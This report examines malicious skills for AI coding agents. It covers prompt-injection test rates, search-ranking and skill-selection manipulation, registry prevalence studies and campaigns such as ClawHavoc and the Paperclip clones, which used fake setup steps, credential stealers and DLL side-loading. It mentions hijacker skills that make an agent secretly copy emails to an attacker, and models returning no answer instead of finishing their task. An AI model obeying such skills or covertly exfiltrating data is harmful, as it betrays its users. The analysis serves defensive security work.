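Anthropic tested Claude Opus 5 for prompt injection before its release in July 2026. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* cites the system card (Anthropic's own report on the model's testing), according to which no attack succeeded in 129 scenarios where the model operated a web browser. In a broader test by the security firm Gray Swan, the attack success rate after 15 attempts was 2.0%, down from 5.5% for the previous model, Opus 4.8. These results are impressive, but a model can distrust every instruction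 in a web page and still do its task, which is not possible with a skill.

*Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (2026) tested models on 43 real attacks, each a piece of hidden text that someone had planted on GitHub to manipulate coding agents. GPT-5.6 Luna, a small, fast model, complied with 8 of them. Claude Haiku 5.5, Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra complied with none. Opus returned no answer in 22 of its 43 runs and Sonnet in 16, which keeps the user safe but may leave the job undone. If the 43 attacks were a random sample, a score of zero would still be compatible with a true compliance rate as high as almost 7%.

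At least some of this progress probably carries over to skills. The rates in Skill-Inject all come from models from 2025 or earlier, so they are probably too high for the best current models, though by how much is unknown. The result for Luna suggests that cheap models lag behind, and people who run an agent constantly in the background have a financial reason to choose them.

### Getting a skill found

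A skill has to reach users before it can affect them. Registry search often relies on an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. The search engine can then rank skills by how close their lists are to the query's. Saha and colleagues tested whether adding a few words to SKILL.md could improve a skill's position in the search results.

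The experiment used 100 skills from ClawHub, the top 20 listed in each of five categories: email, travel, tax, health and prompts. For each skill, a small language model proposed words to append to the file, and a program kept those that brought the text closer to a query for the category. The additions were about 20 tokens long, or 1% of an average SKILL.md. With an OpenAI embedding model, the altered skill scored higher than the original in 86% of comparisons, and its similarity score rose by 16.4% on average.

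A win in such a comparison can be tiny. Words that the researchers optimised in the same way for two other embedding models also beat the original about 80% of the time under OpenAI's model, but raised the score by only 1.3%. Words optimised for OpenAI's model won less than a quarter of comparisons under the other two models, so they usually made the skill harder to find with those models.

Search rankings are a better guide to what users would see. The altered skill reached the top ten in 80% of cases, but it competed with only 20 others, so a randomly placed skill would get there about 48% of the time. The top-three result is stronger evidence, at 56% compared with 14% by chance. The transferred words reached the top ten about half the time and the top three in 14% to 18% of cases, which is hardly better than chance. Words optimised with full access to another model's internals did somewhat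 better, reaching the top ten about 60% of the time. The attack therefore works best for someone who can query the registry's own embedding model, which is easy if the registry uses a commercial model that anyone can buy access to.

A top-ten rate of 80% is unlikely on ClawHub, which has tens of thousands of skills rather than 21. *Surviving the Router* (2026) sets a more realistic test, in which a poisoned skill competes for 75 tasks in a pool of about 80,000 skills. The queries in Saha and colleagues' test were also broad, on the level of "travel" or "tax", while real users tend to ask for something narrower. The added words read like a jumble of loosely related terms, which a registry could easily check for.

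### What downloads are worth

Search on ClawHub also takes popularity into account. Saha and colleagues modelled its ranking with this formula:

score = lexical relevance + vector relevance + 0.08 × log(1 + downloads)

Lexical relevance reflects the words a skill shares with the query, and vector relevance is the similarity between the skill and the query according to the embedding model. Assuming natural logarithms, a skill with 579 downloads, the average in a sample of 3,000, gets 0.08 × ln 580, or about 0.51 points, for popularity, while a new skill gets none. The new skill's first download adds 0.06 points and its first ten add 0.19 in total, about as much as an established skill gains when its downloads increase tenfold.

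If the original text has a similarity of 0.5 to the query, a 16.4% improvement adds 0.08 points, slightly less than a new skill gets from its first two downloads. Wording can therefore determine which of two similarly popular skills ranks higher, but it cannot by itself make up for 500 downloads.

This arithmetic helps explain the results of the researchers' test on new skills. They collected the 50 newest skills on ClawHub, made an altered version of each with no downloads, and compared the scores under their formula. The altered versions won 94% of the comparisons at launch, when the originals had few or no downloads and the scores depended almost entirely on wording. An hour later they won only 40%, presumably because the originals had gained downloads while the altered versions still had none.

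In another test, the researchers assigned the altered skill the average 579 downloads, and it won 74% of the time. It probably had little popularity disadvantage to overcome. The typical skill in their collection had about 850 downloads, which is worth only 0.03 points more than 579, so popularity would have made little difference in most cases if the opponent was the original skill with its own count.

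The popularity term protects established skills from newcomers with clever wording, but it also gives attackers a reason to fake downloads. Under the formula, an attacker who inflated a skill's download count from zero to 579 would gain about six times as much as from the better wording in the example above, so a registry that ranks by downloads needs to check whether they are genuine.

### Getting a skill chosen

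When several skills suit a request, the agent picks one by comparing their descriptions with the request. Saha and colleagues offered an agent two copies of the same skill, one of which had an extra sentence in its description. The extra sentence was praise for the skill's abilities, an instruction to prefer it, a claim about regular updates or a claim about security. They tested GPT-4.1 mini, GPT-5, Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3 235B in an agent program called Hermes. Each model made 2,000 choices, covering 100 skills, four kinds of sentence and five requests per skill. On average, the models picked the altered copy 77.6% of the time, although both copies could do the same things.

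Any of three features of the experiment could account for part of the gap between 50% and 77.6%, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Language models can favour an item because of its position in a list, but Saha and colleagues do not report randomising the order of the two copies, and the one pair they list puts the altered copy first. They also report no control with a neutral extra sentence, which would show whether models prefer a longer description regardless of its content. Finally, in the examples they print, the altered copy has a new name ending in "-pro".

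Wording probably still explains some of the effect, because praise and direct commands shifted the choice more than claims about updates or security did. Name and order cannot account for that difference if they stayed the same across the four kinds of sentence. Repeating the experiment with random order, identical names and a neutral sentence would take little effort and would settle whether wording matters.

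An agent's choice between two otherwise identical skills is the easiest to influence, because the agent has no good reason to prefer either. The experiment does not show that a boastful description would lead an agent to pick a skill over one that fits the request better. The setup resembles one plausible attack, in which someone copies a popular skill, adds a hostile instruction and gives the copy a more boastful description.

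Honest publishers also have a motive to use the same methods. *Implicit Manipulation for Skill Selection in LLM Agents with Semantic Matching* (2026) compares skill selection to the way app stores direct customers, where more traffic can mean more revenue. A registry therefore can't treat a pushy description as proof of malice. But it could forbid sentences that tell the agent which skill to prefer, since they don't tell users what the skill does.

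### From laboratory rates to deployed agents

Multiplying these percentages would not give a meaningful overall chance of an attack, because each experiment starts after the previous step has succeeded, and each uses different skills, models and agent programs. Skill-Inject, for instance, begins with the hostile skill installed and a task that calls for it. Estimating how many people install such a skill requires registry data.

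The agent software that runs the model also affects the outcome. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (2026) tested skill files, with descriptions written by six language models, on two agents, Qwen Code and Gemini CLI. The choice of agent mattered more than which model had written the description. A run counted as a success even if the agent only showed signs of intending to execute the harmful command, so the reported success rates do not measure actual damage. A registry that tests skills with one agent should be cautious about vouching for their behaviour in another.

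The user's request may also affect whether an attack succeeds. *Beyond the Payload* (2026) examined poisoned files in code repositories, which coding agents read much as they read skills. Attacks succeeded most often, and agents raised the fewest alerts, when the user asked the agent to run tests. This held for GPT-5.5, GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, although Sonnet was the most resistant overall. Schmotz and colleagues found no significant effect when they varied the user's request, but they kept the skill the same, so their requests may have been too similar to reveal one.

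Automated trials also leave out the user, who might refuse a command or notice a strange upload. But a user can also make things worse by approving everything, as the PowerPoint demonstration showed. Test containers hold only the files for the task, whereas a real computer may contain years of mail and passwords. This difference affects how much damage a successful attack does more than how likely an attack is to succeed.

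A registry delivers the same text to everyone who installs a skill, so an attack that rarely succeeds can still harm many people. If 10,000 people install a malicious skill and the agent obeys it in 2% of cases, 200 of them become victims. They would probably not be a random 2%, because a model seems to treat the same instruction consistently. Most could be users of one weak model, while the skill appears to work normally for everyone else. A registry that tested the skill only with a strong model would then have no reason to remove it.

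## Counts of malicious and vulnerable skills in public registries

People's exposure to malicious skills depends partly on how many the registries list, and published estimates differ greatly. *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) flagged 26.1% of the skills collected from two registries. A month later, Liu, Chen and colleagues collected skills from the same registries and confirmed 0.16% as malicious. Yi Liu is a first author of both papers. The percentages differ by a factor of about 160 because the two teams counted different things.

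### Malicious, vulnerable and flagged skills

A malicious skill is one built to harm whoever installs it. A vulnerable skill has a weakness that an attacker could use, whatever its author intended. A scanner cannot observe intent, so it flags patterns, such as a script that reads a password and contacts a server. Malicious skills, vulnerable skills and many harmless ones contain such patterns, so a count of flagged skills mixes the three.

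A study of leaked credentials by Chen and colleagues shows how much work it takes to separate malicious skills from vulnerable ones. They drew a random sample of 17,022 from the 170,226 skills that the index SkillsMP listed on 12 February 2026. They searched text and code for signs that a skill handled credentials carelessly or suspiciously, which narrowed the sample to 3,156 candidates. They then ran each candidate six times with Claude Code in a container holding fake credentials, marked so that they could trace a leak to a particular skill. Three runs used an ordinary task, and in the other three the outside content that the skill processed contained a hostile instruction.

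The researchers reviewed a skill by hand if it exposed or transmitted credentials in at least two ordinary runs or at least one hostile run. The table shows how they classified the 1,427 skills that met this condition.

| When credentials left the skill | Harmless | Vulnerable | Malicious |
| - | - | - | - |
| Under attack, and in at most one ordinary run | 0 | 237 | 0 |
| Under attack and in ordinary use | 0 | 19 | 72 |
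| In ordinary use only | 907 | 181 | 11 |

The 907 harmless skills repeatedly sent out credentials, but this was documented and necessary for their tasks. For example, a skill that checks a mailbox has to send a password to the mail server. Without the manual review, the study would have reported almost three times as many leaks.

The final count was 437 vulnerable skills (2.6% of the sample) and 83 malicious ones (0.5%). Of the vulnerable skills, 352 exposed secrets in their output, typically because the developer had left debugging messages in a script. Since the model receives that output, an attacker may be able to get the model to repeat it.

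Scaling the 83 malicious skills up to all of SkillsMP gives an estimate of about 830, or between 650 and 1,000 if sampling error is the only uncertainty. The actual uncertainty is greater because malicious skills are copied, so they are not independent of one another. Chen and colleagues traced one malicious payload to 330 files in 70 repositories, under 15 skill names. Their search also began with credentials, so the count would miss a skill that only deletes files.

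### The published rates

Two further counts cover ClawHub. Snyk (2026) scanned the whole registry, and *ClawdPwned* is an audit of 2,556 of its skills. The table lists the rates from highest to lowest.

| Study | Registry and date | Skills | What counted | How the team checked | Rate |
| - | - | - | - | - | - |
| Snyk | ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | Any security flaw | Rules and models | 36.8% |
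| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | 31,132 | Any of 14 risky patterns | Rules and models | 26.1% |
| Snyk | ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | A critical flaw | Rules and models | 13.4% |
| Liu, Wang and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, December 2025 | 31,132 | A high-severity pattern | Rules and models | 5.2% |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | 17,022 | Any credential leak | Test runs and manual review | 3.1% |
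| Snyk | ClawHub, February 2026 | 3,984 | A confirmed malicious payload | Manual review | Up to 1.9% |
| *ClawdPwned* | ClawHub | 2,556 | Likely malicious | Audit against a standard list of risks | 1.9% |
| Chen and colleagues | SkillsMP, February 2026 | 17,022 | A malicious skill that leaks credentials | Test runs and manual review | 0.5% |
| Liu, Chen and colleagues | skills.rest and SkillsMP, January 2026 | 98,380 | Confirmed malicious behaviour | Test runs and manual review | 0.16% |

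The share of skills counted as unsafe falls as the definition narrows from any weakness to proven malice. Confirmed rates are several times higher on ClawHub than on SkillsMP, probably in part because SkillsMP indexes public GitHub repositories. Many of the skills it indexes may be working files that projects wrote for their own use, which add to the total but include few attacks.

Two large collections from autumn 2026 are less useful for estimating the rate of malicious skills in a registry. VirusTotal's *How Some Malicious AI Skills Hide Instructions from Reviewers* (2026) is part of a series that analysed 35,878 submitted skills. People often submit files to a malware-scanning service because they already suspect the files are malicious, so the proportion of malicious skills could be far higher among submissions than in a registry.

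*Plug and Pray*, a report by the security vendor OX Security, is based on the other collection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OX analysed 542,207 components between July and October 2026, including skills, npm packages, PyPI packages and MCP servers (programs that give agents tools through the Model Context Protocol). The percentages for skills appear to be shares of the skills OX had already flagged, so they do not measure how common flagged skills are. Of these, 26% contained prompt injection or hostile text in a tool's description, and 44% contained instructions for the agent to send data out. The 26% is therefore unrelated to the 26.1% in the table.

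None of the flagged skills ran code at installation, which is expected given how agents load them. Of the flagged MCP servers, 22% contained prompt injection or hostile descriptions, and 16% ran code on installation or import. OX could identify the source's owner for 70% of MCP servers, compared with 93% of npm packages. Two other percentages probably also describe MCP servers, though the magazine's wording is ambiguous: 67% ran on the publisher's own infrastructure, and 82% were malicious from the first version OX saw.

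### Several rates from one study

Liu, Wang and colleagues collected 42,447 skills. They dropped duplicates, near-empty files, non-English skills, and 7,353 entries whose repositories no longer existed. Two programs screened the remaining 31,132, one using fixed patterns and the other using text classifiers. At least one program flagged 12,847 skills. Claude 3.5 Sonnet then assessed each of these, and 8,126 stayed flagged. The procedure leaned towards flagging, since the model needed a confidence of 0.6 to confirm a finding but 0.8 to overturn one from the pattern scanner.

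Almost half of the 8,126 flagged skills (3,985) had only low-severity patterns, such as a dependency without a fixed version or a request for more permissions than the task needs. A careless author can introduce either without malicious intent. Another 2,522 had medium-severity patterns, such as sending data to an outside address.

The remaining 1,619 make up the 5.2% that the abstract describes as "strongly suggesting malicious intent". The researchers ranked the 14 patterns in advance and gave each skill the rank of its worst pattern, without judging the intent behind each skill. The top rank includes disguised code and hidden instructions, but also downloading and running a script, which many legitimate installation guides recommend.

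The researchers reviewed the 87 most alarming skills by hand and found clear signs of malice in 23, which is 0.07% of all the skills in the study, or about one for every 350 flagged. This figure is a minimum, because they did not review every high-severity skill by hand, but it shows that the share of skills flagged is a poor guide to how many are malicious.

The pipeline flagged 67.4% of skills for security testing, because legitimate security work can involve suspicious-looking actions, such as searching for passwords to find weak ones. The researchers reviewed 60 of these flagged skills and judged that 68.3% were behaving as legitimate security-testing tools should.

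Skills with scripts were flagged 1.7 times as often as text-only skills (40.6% compared with 24.2%). The paper says they are 2.12 times as likely to have a vulnerability, but 2.12 is the ratio of the odds, not of the rates.

### The counts from ClawHub

Snyk found at least one flaw of any kind in 1,467 skills (36.8%). These flaws include fetching third-party content, which is often the whole purpose of a skill and applied to 17.7% of skills on ClawHub. Snyk's table puts prompt injection at 2.6%, and its reviewers confirmed 76 malicious payloads. These results don't match Snyk's headline, which gives figures of 36% for prompt injection and 1,467 for malicious payloads. Snyk's *Exploring the Threat Landscape of Agent Skills* states that the categories below critical indicate exposure to risk rather than intent.

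The critical flaws, found in 534 skills, are prompt injection, malicious code and suspicious downloads. Suspicious downloads are the most common, at 10.9% of all skills, and a program released by an unfamiliar GitHub user can be enough for a skill to be flagged. Snyk reports no critical false alarms among the 100 most popular skills on skills.sh, but that result is compatible with a false-alarm rate of up to 3%, which would mean about 120 false alarms on ClawHub. The rate could also be higher among less popular skills, because their authors are more likely to look unfamiliar.

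Snyk gives no percentage for the 76 confirmed payloads. If all 76 were among the 3,984 skills scanned, they made up 1.9%. But Snyk published its results on the date it gives for the scan, and only 8 were still on ClawHub then, so the others may have disappeared before the scan. The percentage could also be too low, because Snyk's reviewers examined only hundreds of skills and could have missed some payloads.

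*ClawdPwned* classifies 49 skills as likely malicious, also 1.9%. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both studies list skills from the same two publishers. Snyk reports that one of these publishers had uploaded more than 40 near-identical skills. In a registry of about 4,000 skills, 40 such uploads add a percentage point to the rate, so a campaign such as ClawHavoc can change it within days.

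Some of the examples in *ClawdPwned* would also be hard to classify. One skill uses multiple accounts to manipulate votes on Reddit, which harms Reddit's users rather than the person who installs it. Another collects full card details and makes purchases on its own, which could describe either a tool for theft or a badly designed shopping assistant.

### From 98,380 skills to 157

Liu, Chen and colleagues applied the strictest test to the largest collection of skills. In January 2026 they gathered 25,187 from skills.rest and 73,193 from SkillsMP, then narrowed them down in three stages.

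They first searched scripts and SKILL.md files for 14 suspicious patterns, and used GPT-5.2 to check the instructions for attempts to override the user, hide text from people or push the agent into unsafe actions. This left 4,287 candidates, or 4.4% of the collection. The share flagged depends heavily on which patterns are chosen. The December study also used 14 patterns and flagged 26.1% of skills from the same registries, but its list included dependencies without a fixed version, the most common pattern in its hand-categorised sample. The new list left that pattern out.

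The researchers then ran each candidate in an isolated container with fake credentials and recorded its network traffic, file access and system calls for up to 60 seconds. They started skills both in the documented way and with requests written by GPT-5.2, and repeated the runs with varying inputs. 762 skills did something suspicious, such as sending out a fake credential or contacting a server that their documentation did not mention.

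Two of the researchers then independently reviewed all 762 skills. They examined the logs and the code, and compared what each skill did with what it claimed to do. A skill counted as malicious only if both judged it at least probably malicious. They confirmed 157 as malicious, about one in 630 of the skills collected.

The registries eventually removed all 157 skills after Liu, Chen and colleagues reported them. The researchers treat the removals as independent confirmation that the skills were malicious, but this is modest evidence, since a maintainer who receives a detailed malware report has little reason to keep the skill.

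They also claim a precision of 99.6%, meaning that almost every skill the pipeline classifies as malicious is malicious. They measured this on 150 of the 157 malicious skills they had already confirmed and 150 benign skills that matched no pattern. The test therefore left out harmless skills that look suspicious, which are the difficult cases.

At least one of the 157 skills may be a researcher's test sample. Its name contains the word "Injected", and it adds three lines to a legitimate presentation skill and closely resembles the PowerPoint demonstration by Schmotz, Abdelnabi and Andriushchenko. An index that collects skills from public GitHub repositories will also pick up test material.

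### One publisher and two types of attacker

A single publisher made 85 of the 157 malicious skills, or 54.1%. All 85 follow one template: each imitates a different brand, assures users that their credentials are never transmitted, and has them run a program from the attacker's server. Without this publisher, 72 malicious skills remain, or 0.07% of the collection, and SkillsMP's rate drops from 0.19% to 0.07%, close to the 0.08% rate of skills.rest.

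Liu, Chen and colleagues distinguish two types of attacker, which they call Data Thieves and Agent Hijackers. The 110 Data Thief skills download and run outside code, usually to collect credentials. The 16 Agent Hijacker skills override the agent's instructions without downloading code. One Agent Hijacker email skill, for instance, makes the agent send the attacker a hidden copy of messages and not mention it. Eight skills use both methods, and 23 use neither.

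The researchers argue that attackers tend to choose one method or the other. They support this with an odds ratio of 0.11, where 1 would mean that the two methods were unrelated and 0 that they never occurred together. The published counts give nearly the same value:

(8 × 23) / (110 × 16) ≈ 0.10

But this calculation treats 85 copies of one template as 85 separate decisions. At least 83 of them download and run code, so at least 75 of the 110 skills by Data Thieves come from one publisher. Suppose that none of that publisher's skills overrides instructions and that the other two use neither method. Leaving out all 85 then gives:

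(8 × 21) / (27 × 16) ≈ 0.39

With only 72 skills left, a value of 0.39 could easily be due to chance. The two types are still worth distinguishing because a monitor that detects downloaded code may miss an instruction to deceive the user. It is unclear whether attackers in general avoid combining the methods.

The researchers count each harmful pattern in a skill as a separate finding, which gives 632 findings, or about four per skill. The dominant publisher accounts for 370 of them, so averages from this dataset reflect that publisher's template more than the methods of attackers as a group.

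### Commands written as text

The 84.2% figure that Li and colleagues cite comes from this dataset, in which 532 of the 632 findings were in SKILL.md. Liu, Chen and colleagues conclude that scanners need to interpret natural language as well as analyse code. This is true for some attacks, but Liu, Chen and colleagues themselves classify most of the findings in SKILL.md as another kind.

Only 209 findings (33.1%) are attacks through instructions, such as telling the agent to ignore its user. Even if all 209 are in SKILL.md, at least 323 of the 532 findings there are of other kinds. The most common pattern overall, with 159 findings, is a command to download a program and run it. A simple rule can recognise such a command in a text file as it would in a script. Many scanners could therefore improve considerably by applying their existing rules to SKILL.md.

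Studies also label the same line of a skill differently. Snyk found prompt injection in 91% of its confirmed malicious skills, whereas Liu, Chen and colleagues found overridden or hidden instructions in 24% of theirs (38 of 157). In an example of its scanner's output, Snyk labels a disguised installation command as prompt injection, a suspicious download and malicious code. Liu, Chen and colleagues put downloading and running code in a separate category, so they would probably not have counted this command as an attack through instructions.

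### Attacks the test runs missed

Sixty seconds may be too short to catch a malicious skill. To estimate how many attacks they had missed, Liu, Chen and colleagues had two researchers review a random sample of 413 of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates. The reviewers classed 8 of these (1.9%) as missed attacks that store something in one session and run it in a later one. Scaled up to all 4,130 candidates, this suggests about 78 missed attacks, or roughly 40 to 155 allowing for sampling error. Adding 78 would raise the malicious rate from 0.16% to 0.24%.

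The total is far less certain because of a much larger group of skills. The reviewers found that 93.2% of the sample contained triggers that the tests had not activated, such as a date or the name of a particular computer. The appendix calls these skills "dormant malware". If they are, the collection held about 3,850 more malicious skills, and about 4% of its skills were malicious.

Other results in the paper make the dormant-malware reading hard to believe. The reviewers did not confirm 605 of the 762 skills that behaved suspiciously in the test runs, and the paper describes most of those 605 as benign tools. More than half of 605 would be over 7% of the 4,130 unconfirmed candidates, but legitimate security tools made up only 4.9% of the sample. The dormant-malware reading would also mean that about 95% of the candidates from the first stage were malicious, but Liu, Chen and colleagues put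 the precision of the best comparable scanner at 1.1% or less. Perhaps many of the triggers were ordinary conditions, as in a deployment script that acts only on a company's live server.

The 94,093 skills that matched no pattern are another gap. The researchers checked 150 of them for use as benign examples and replaced 12 on which they disagreed. Even if 150 randomly chosen skills had all been clean, that result would be compatible with a malicious rate of up to 2%, or nearly 1,900 skills. The 157 confirmed malicious skills are a fairly reliable minimum, but the data don't give a useful upper limit.

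### An espionage campaign that did not use skills

Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a campaign by GTG-1002, Anthropic's name for a Chinese state-sponsored group, as evidence that attackers already exploit skills. They write that the group used a harmless-looking skill to install a lasting backdoor. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a different kind of attack, in which the group used Claude Code, with tools connected through the Model Context Protocol, to target roughly 30 organisations. The group got the model to help by posing as a security firm running defensive tests. MITRE, which keeps a public catalogue of attack techniques, also describes Claude Code and connected tools.

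The dates do not fit either, because Anthropic detected the campaign in mid-September 2025, a month before it introduced the skill format. The attackers were the agent's own users, so the campaign does not belong in any count of skill attacks. The paper's other example of a real-world incident, a skill that delivered ransomware, was a demonstration by researchers at the security company Cato, as Liu, Wang and colleagues make clear. These errors do not affect the count of 157 confirmed skills, which rests on the team's own tests and reviews.

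### Installations, victims and losses

All these rates describe a registry on a particular date, so they omit malicious skills that moderators had already removed and do not reflect how long the remaining ones had been available. Liu, Wang and colleagues dropped 7,353 entries, 17.3% of their original collection, because the repositories were gone. If malicious skills disappear sooner than others, the study's figures are too low.

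Old rates are also unreliable for estimating current totals. When Liu, Chen and colleagues repeated their collection later in 2026, they found 12.6 times as many skills. Applying the old rate of 0.16% to the new total gives about 2,000 malicious skills, but this assumes that one publisher's 85 copies have grown in number as fast as everyone else's skills.

A rate per skill also doesn't show how many people use each one. A registry where 1% of skills are malicious could have no victims if nobody installs them, while a single popular malicious skill could affect thousands of people. Liu, Wang and colleagues describe a backup skill that secretly collected credentials and had 2,847 downloads. A download count is more informative than a prevalence rate, but it can overstate installations because crawlers also download skills and attackers can inflate the number.

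A person who installs a malicious skill is not necessarily a victim, because the agent may never use the skill or may refuse the harmful step. Snyk says it does not assume that every malicious skill leads to a successful attack. Test runs show what a skill can do in a container with fake credentials, but counting victims would require installation records for each version of a skill and evidence from the computers of people who installed it. Losses are even harder to measure, because a thief may use a stolen key months later, and the affected company may never learn which skill took it.

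## Attacks recorded in public registries

Nobody has a reliable count of victims, but security companies have traced several attacks from the first upload to the takedown. The three best-documented campaigns are from 2026. In the first, attackers presented malware as software that a skill needed. In the second, an attacker copied a real collection of skills and later altered the copies. The third spread working copies of well-known skills that contained a Windows trojan.

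### ClawHavoc

On 1 February 2026 the security company Koi disclosed that 341 of the 2,857 skills on ClawHub were malicious. Koi (2026) attributed 335 of them to a single campaign, which it named ClawHavoc. Koi researcher Oren Yomtov used an OpenClaw agent to help with the audit and then checked every finding himself.

The attackers offered skills that OpenClaw users were likely to search for. About a third were presented as cryptocurrency tools, and 57 as tools for summarising YouTube videos, downloading them or fetching their thumbnails. Another 29 had names close to that of ClawHub's own command-line tool, to catch anyone who mistyped it. According to *ClawHavoc* (2026), a report by the Chinese security company Antiy, the skills came with manuals of 500 to 700 lines, probably written by AI.

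The attack relied on a prerequisites section that claimed the skill would not work without a helper program. Windows users were told to download an archive from GitHub and run the program inside it. The archive had a password, so antivirus software could not inspect its contents. Mac users were told to copy a command from a text-sharing site into Terminal, the Mac's command-line program. The attackers could change the text on that site without changing the published skill. A registry could reasonably hold back any skill whose setup steps lead to a password-protected archive or a script on a text-sharing site, because legitimate skills rarely need either.

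On Windows the program was a trojan that recorded keystrokes. On Macs it was Atomic Stealer, which criminals rent on Telegram for $500 to $1,000 a month. It displayed a fake password prompt, then collected saved passwords, browser data, chat logs, cryptocurrency wallets and SSH keys, which give access to servers. The security company Trend Micro found that the version it examined also took databases from the password manager KeePass, but not the configuration files where developers often store keys.

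Six of the 341 skills did not belong to the main campaign. Three asked users to download a fake authentication program. Two were working search tools for the betting site Polymarket, with a backdoor deep in their code that gave the attacker a live command line whenever someone ran a search. The last posed as a weather tool and sent out OpenClaw's configuration file, which contains keys for paid AI services. The Polymarket and weather skills needed no fake setup step, so users could lose data even if they refused every suspicious download.

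By 3 February OpenClaw's community had announced that it had removed the malicious skills by hand. But when Antiy published its report two days later, 60 malicious skills from one account were still available, with 14,285 downloads in total.

OpenClaw's founder, Peter Steinberger, also added a way for users to report skills. ClawHub automatically hides a skill once three people report it, and each person can have up to 20 active reports. This works for an occasional bad skill but not for mass uploads. Hiding the 677 skills that Antiy attributes to the busiest account would take 2,031 reports from at least 102 people, so banning the account would be much quicker. Three hostile users could also hide a legitimate skill.

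### Reconciling the ClawHavoc counts

OpenSourceMalware's *Malicious ClawHub Skills Target OpenClaw Users* (2026) found 28 malicious skills from 27 to 29 January. The mass uploads began on 31 January, when, by Antiy's count, seven accounts published 386 malicious skills. Totals therefore depend heavily on when a company looked and whether it included skills ClawHub had already removed. VirusTotal (2026) counted only those skills from the busiest account, hightower6eu, that its own AI tool had analysed.

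| Source | Date of count | What it counted | Malicious skills |
| - | - | - | - |
| Koi | 1 February | All skills then on ClawHub | 341 |
| VirusTotal | 2 February | Skills analysed from hightower6eu | 314 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Full upload history, 12 accounts | 1,184 |
| Antiy | 5 February | Full upload history of hightower6eu | 677 |
| Koi | 16 February | All findings so far | 824 |

Antiy's total is higher than Koi's later one mainly because Antiy searched the upload history. Koi would have missed any skill that an attacker uploaded after one scan and ClawHub deleted before the next. Antiy also counted "packages", so it may have counted several versions of one skill separately. Its total covers every malicious skill it found, not just those from ClawHavoc.

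The figures for hightower6eu are reasonably consistent. Antiy attributes 354 uploads on 31 January to this account. VirusTotal had analysed 314 of the account's skills by 2 February and noted that the number was still growing. The account could have reached 677 by 5 February through further uploads, new versions or both. It and the second-busiest account were responsible for 90% of Antiy's total.

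Two other security companies, SlowMist and Acronis, reported 472 and 575 malicious skills, respectively. Both totals fall between Koi's two counts, which is consistent with counting while the campaign was growing, though different criteria could also explain them. All these totals largely cover the same skills, so adding them together would count many skills more than once.

Koi's first count gives a malicious rate of 11.9%, about six times the highest rate of confirmed malicious skills that Snyk's data support for ClawHub in the same month. ClawHub's removals could explain most of this gap. Koi's 824 include skills that ClawHub had already deleted, so dividing that number by the 10,700 skills on ClawHub in mid-February would be misleading.

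### The Paperclip clones on skills.sh

The second campaign began with copies of legitimate skills. Zenity Labs' *Attackers Target Agents via The Skill Supply Chain* traces it to a GitHub account that imitated the makers of Paperclip, a popular AI tool. On 2 July 2026 the attacker registered a lookalike web domain and uploaded a full copy of Paperclip's source code, including a set of useful skills. The copied skills appeared on skills.sh on 5 July with their original text.

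On 6 July the attacker put malicious code into the copied server software but did not change the skills. On 11 July he added a malicious setup guide in seven places in the repository, including several skill folders. Anyone who reviewed the skills before then would have found nothing wrong with them. The skills were still on the trending list later that month.

The main skill files still described legitimate work and referred the agent to the setup guide only when Paperclip needed to be installed or started. Several skills contained no malicious command but referred the agent to a skill that included the guide. The attack exploited the way agents load skills in stages. A reviewer who read only SKILL.md would have missed it, so a registry has to check every file that a skill refers to, including files in other skills.

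The guide presented the attacker's copy as the only supported source of Paperclip, and had the agent download and run a program from his server. On a Mac or Linux computer, the program searched 127 locations for SSH keys, cloud credentials, package registry access tokens, and AI coding tool settings, and sent what it found to the same server. Zenity confirmed this behaviour by running the skills in isolation.

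The same attacker published two packages on PyPI that contained versions of the same credential stealer. Defenders identified the first in under two hours and the second within an hour, though both packages recorded some downloads until 26 July. The altered skills stayed on skills.sh for about three weeks, until Zenity noticed them on 1 August while preparing a conference talk. The packages were easier to detect because they contained the stealer itself, whereas the skills contained only instructions to fetch it. PyPI probably also benefits from having many more outside researchers who watch new uploads.

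According to Vercel's account of its vetting, the next reported installation should have triggered a new review by Claude, because the setup guide had changed the contents of skill folders. This makes the delay harder to explain. Either this review process was not yet running in July or the review failed to stop the altered skills, but the published timeline does not show which.

Vercel and GitHub removed the skills, listings and repositories within 12 hours of Zenity reporting the campaign. Copies may survive in other repositories and on users' computers, which neither company could clear.

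#### What 1.7 million installations means

By 2 August skills.sh displayed more than 1.7 million installations for the Paperclip family. Zenity Labs stress that this total is the sum of several skills' counters, not a count of people. Figures for 11 July suggest how much it overstates the number of users. That day the leading skill had 7,800 installations and all six together had 46,600, an average of about 7,770 each. Six skills are unlikely to attract such similar numbers of people independently, so users or an automated process probably installed them as a set.

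If that was still true in August, 1.7 million corresponds to about 280,000 installations of the set. That number would still include repeat installations by the same people, automated builds that start from a fresh computer each time, and any reports the attacker faked. One skill already showed 2,264 installations on 5 July, three days after the attacker created the repository, which seems a lot for an unknown copy. Zenity does not accuse the attacker of inflating the counters, but Vercel could check its records for bursts of reports from the same source.

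Some of the counted installations also took place before 11 July, while the skills were still clean. Others would have caused no harm because the agent had no reason to open the setup guide. The number of victims could therefore be far below 280,000, but Zenity gives no estimate.

### TrojanPony

In late November, the security company AIR reported a third campaign, which it named TrojanPony. AIR had already reached roughly 26,000 agents with a harmless test skill in June, according to The Hacker News (2026). Most details of TrojanPony come from press accounts. Between 26 July and 1 August, a GitHub account published altered versions of popular skills, according to Tamindir's *Sahte Claude Code Projeleri, Bilgisayarınıza Trojan Bulaştırabilir* (2026). One of these skills was ponytail, which makes a coding agent write as little code as possible. The account presented the copies as improvements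 and kept the original functions, so users had little reason to suspect them.

Clubic's *De faux plugins pour Claude Code volent des mots de passe* reports that the installation command for the copy of ponytail started a hidden Windows program. In a copy of another skill, agents-council, the program started every time someone used the tool. The program was a genuine, digitally signed updater for the text editor Notepad++, which the attacker had renamed and placed next to a malicious code library. Windows programs often load libraries from their own folder, so the updater loaded the attacker's file. This old technique is called DLL side-loading. A registry can counter it by refusing unexplained executable files in a skill folder.

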